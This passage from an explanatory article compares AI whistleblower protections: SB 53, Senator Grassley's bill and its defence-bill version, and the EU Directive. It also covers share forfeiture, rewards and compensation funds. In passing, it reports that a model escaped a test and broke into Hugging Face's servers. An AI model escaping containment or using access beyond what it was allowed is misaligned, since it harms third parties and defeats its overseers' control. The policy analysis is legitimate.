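SB 53 also protects employees who report that the company has violated the law itself. This protection may prove more useful, because the law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If OpenAI promised in its framework to run a test and then skipped it, an employee could report that without having to claim that 50 people could die.

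Under either heading, the employee has to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem. METR, Greenblatt and journalists are not on the list. Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but even an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices might not count as a colleague under the law.

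An employee could thus be legally protected for sending information to the attorney general but dismissed for sending the same information to METR. California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity risks from its models. His office could have used what safety researchers knew, but it may have been less able than METR to judge a technical argument about model designs.

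SB 53 might still help the three researchers if they had raised a qualifying concern with their managers and OpenAI dismissed them partly for that. An employee has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. OpenAI would have to tell a court which rules the researchers had broken, which it has not told the public.

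This shift in the burden of proof matters because companies seldom give a safety complaint as the reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise concerns of their own.

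California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal acts to the government or to a manager, but not one who reports a danger that is legal. An employee who reported the Hugging Face break-in to the authorities while OpenAI was still keeping it quiet might have relied on that law, since breaking into another company's servers is normally a crime.

### Three proposals in Congress

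Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve 50 casualties. Federal law has long used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They consider the bill the strongest of the proposals, though their article is advocacy.

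An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a good argument under this bill, because a model able to escape a test and break into another company's servers could do the same to a hospital. As under SB 53, the employee would have to report to the government or inside the company. The bill lets employees report to members of Congress, so a researcher could have gone to Casar.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment also covers contractors. This could matter a lot as outside evaluators start working inside AI companies. For example, a METR researcher under contract to OpenAI who found a serious danger might be able to report it to the government with the same protection as an employee.

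The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares the strengths of Grassley's bill only "to an extent". Those strengths include protecting workers who reasonably believe what they report and barring contracts that force later disputes into private arbitration.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Congress had not finished the defence bill, and senators propose far more amendments to it than they adopt. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

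### European protection

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. More of what worries AI researchers is therefore illegal in Europe than in the United States, which makes it easier to report under a law that protects people who report breaches.

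The Directive also gives people more freedom to speak to the press than the American measures do. They may go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and no appropriate action has followed within the time allowed, normally three months. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to the authorities could expose them to retaliation.

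Even this would not fit the OpenAI case well, because a private Signal message to an expert is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. In some circumstances, an employee in Europe could have more protection for giving a newspaper evidence of an illegal danger than for privately asking METR whether the danger was real, which seems backwards.

An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer, while one at OpenAI's Dublin office can rely on Irish law, which implements the Directive. Google DeepMind's staff in London can rely only on British law, since Britain has left the EU.

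### Would these laws have stopped OpenAI's 2024 agreements?

The measures differ most on the points that mattered in OpenAI's departure papers. In the two American columns, the answers about shares are inferred from general bans on retaliation, which don't mention them.

| Question | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill version | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it override contract terms that forbid a protected report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
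| Does taking shares count as retaliation? | Probably | Probably | Yes, as a financial loss |
| Does it cover former staff? | Not expressly | Apparently | Yes |
| Does it protect disclosures to outside experts? | No | No | Probably not |
| Does it protect disclosures to the press? | No | No | Yes, under conditions |

SB 53's gap for former staff matters because OpenAI made its threat as people were leaving. If a company cancelled a current safety researcher's shares for writing to the attorney general, that would almost certainly be retaliation. But if the researcher resigned, wrote to the attorney general a month later and then lost the shares, the company could argue that they were no longer a covered employee. A court might reject that argument, but someone with $2 million at stake would not want to risk writing before the question was settled.

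Valuing the loss is also difficult. A dismissed employee who wins a retaliation case can usually recover lost wages. At an AI company, the lost shares are worth far more than the lost wages, but their value depends on whether the employee would have stayed until the shares vested and what they would then have sold for. If a researcher loses 10,000 unvested shares when the price is $100 and it reaches $300 by the time of the trial, the company may argue for $1 million and the researcher for $3 million. A law could avoid much of this dispute by requiring the company to restore the shares.

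Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for federal protection with Kokotajlo's example. Yet neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have spared him from choosing between keeping his units and being free to criticise OpenAI in public. Both measures override only contract terms that block protected reports, so a company could still ask a departing employee to promise not to criticise it in a newspaper. The "Right to Warn" letter demanded that companies leave critics' vested shares alone, but employees still depend mostly on company promises for that protection.

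Congress or California could bar companies from making vested shares conditional on silence. Lawmakers would not have to define what counts as a danger or whom an employee may properly tell, and companies could still sue anyone who reveals trade secrets. The ban would have little effect on the three researchers dismissed in 2026, because their dispute is about confidential information and their greatest loss was probably their jobs and unvested shares.

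For cases like theirs, a law could add approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. The evaluators would have to keep technical details secret and meet government security standards. The part of Bullock's objection that concerns private organisations in general would be weaker against such a short list. But someone would have to decide which organisations belonged on it, and AI companies would lobby hard over the choice.

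### Rewards and compensation funds

Protection from retaliation at best restores what a whistleblower has lost, usually after years in court, while a reward could leave them better off. SB 53 and Grassley's bill offer no rewards, and the EU Directive lets member states decide whether to give whistleblowers financial help.

The SEC's method of paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty works only if the penalty is large. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If California paid the same percentages, a researcher who exposed one violation would receive at most $300,000, which is 15 per cent of a $2 million shareholding. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. A tenth of that would be worth more than almost any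 employee's shares, but the EU doesn't pay informants a share of such fines.

Rewards based on penalties also favor late reports over early ones, which is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting fraud. If a researcher reports a dangerous model early and the company fixes it, there may be no violation and no fine, so the most useful warning earns nothing. A researcher who waits until the company has clearly broken the law has a better claim. A regulator could pay for useful information whether or not it led to a fine, but would then have to estimate how much harm a disaster that never happened would have done.

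A compensation fund would instead pay whistleblowers for what they lose. Covering only their legal costs would change little. For the departing employee with $2 million in vested units discussed earlier, refusing to sign made financial sense only with a better than 98 per cent chance of winning in court. If a fund paid the whole legal bill, that threshold would fall only to 97.5 per cent, because the units are most of what is at stake. If the fund also replaced three-quarters of any units lost, the threshold would fall to 90 per cent.

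Money need not be a serious obstacle. A levy of 0.001% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would raise about $8.5 million, enough to replace the full holdings of four people who lost $2 million each. It would not be enough to replace the holdings of an early employee with $100 million, so a fund would need a cap, but people that rich can generally afford to lose some of their shares.

Deciding whom to pay would be harder. A fund that accepted only people who had made legally protected reports would turn away Kokotajlo and perhaps all three of the researchers OpenAI dismissed. If it paid more freely, its trustees would have to decide whether someone like Korbak had leaked secrets or done his job, probably without seeing the company's evidence. As a compromise, the fund could lend dismissed employees enough to live on and pay a lawyer, and require repayment only if they won compensation from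 the company. The loan would not make up for lost shares, but it might let an employee hold out long enough for a court to hear both sides.

Payments can also make a warning less credible, and Coxon seems to have feared that shares would do the same. A company could easily claim that a whistleblower who stood to collect millions was motivated by money. Compensation for a proven loss is less vulnerable to that claim than a reward, because it leaves the whistleblower no richer than if they had kept quiet.
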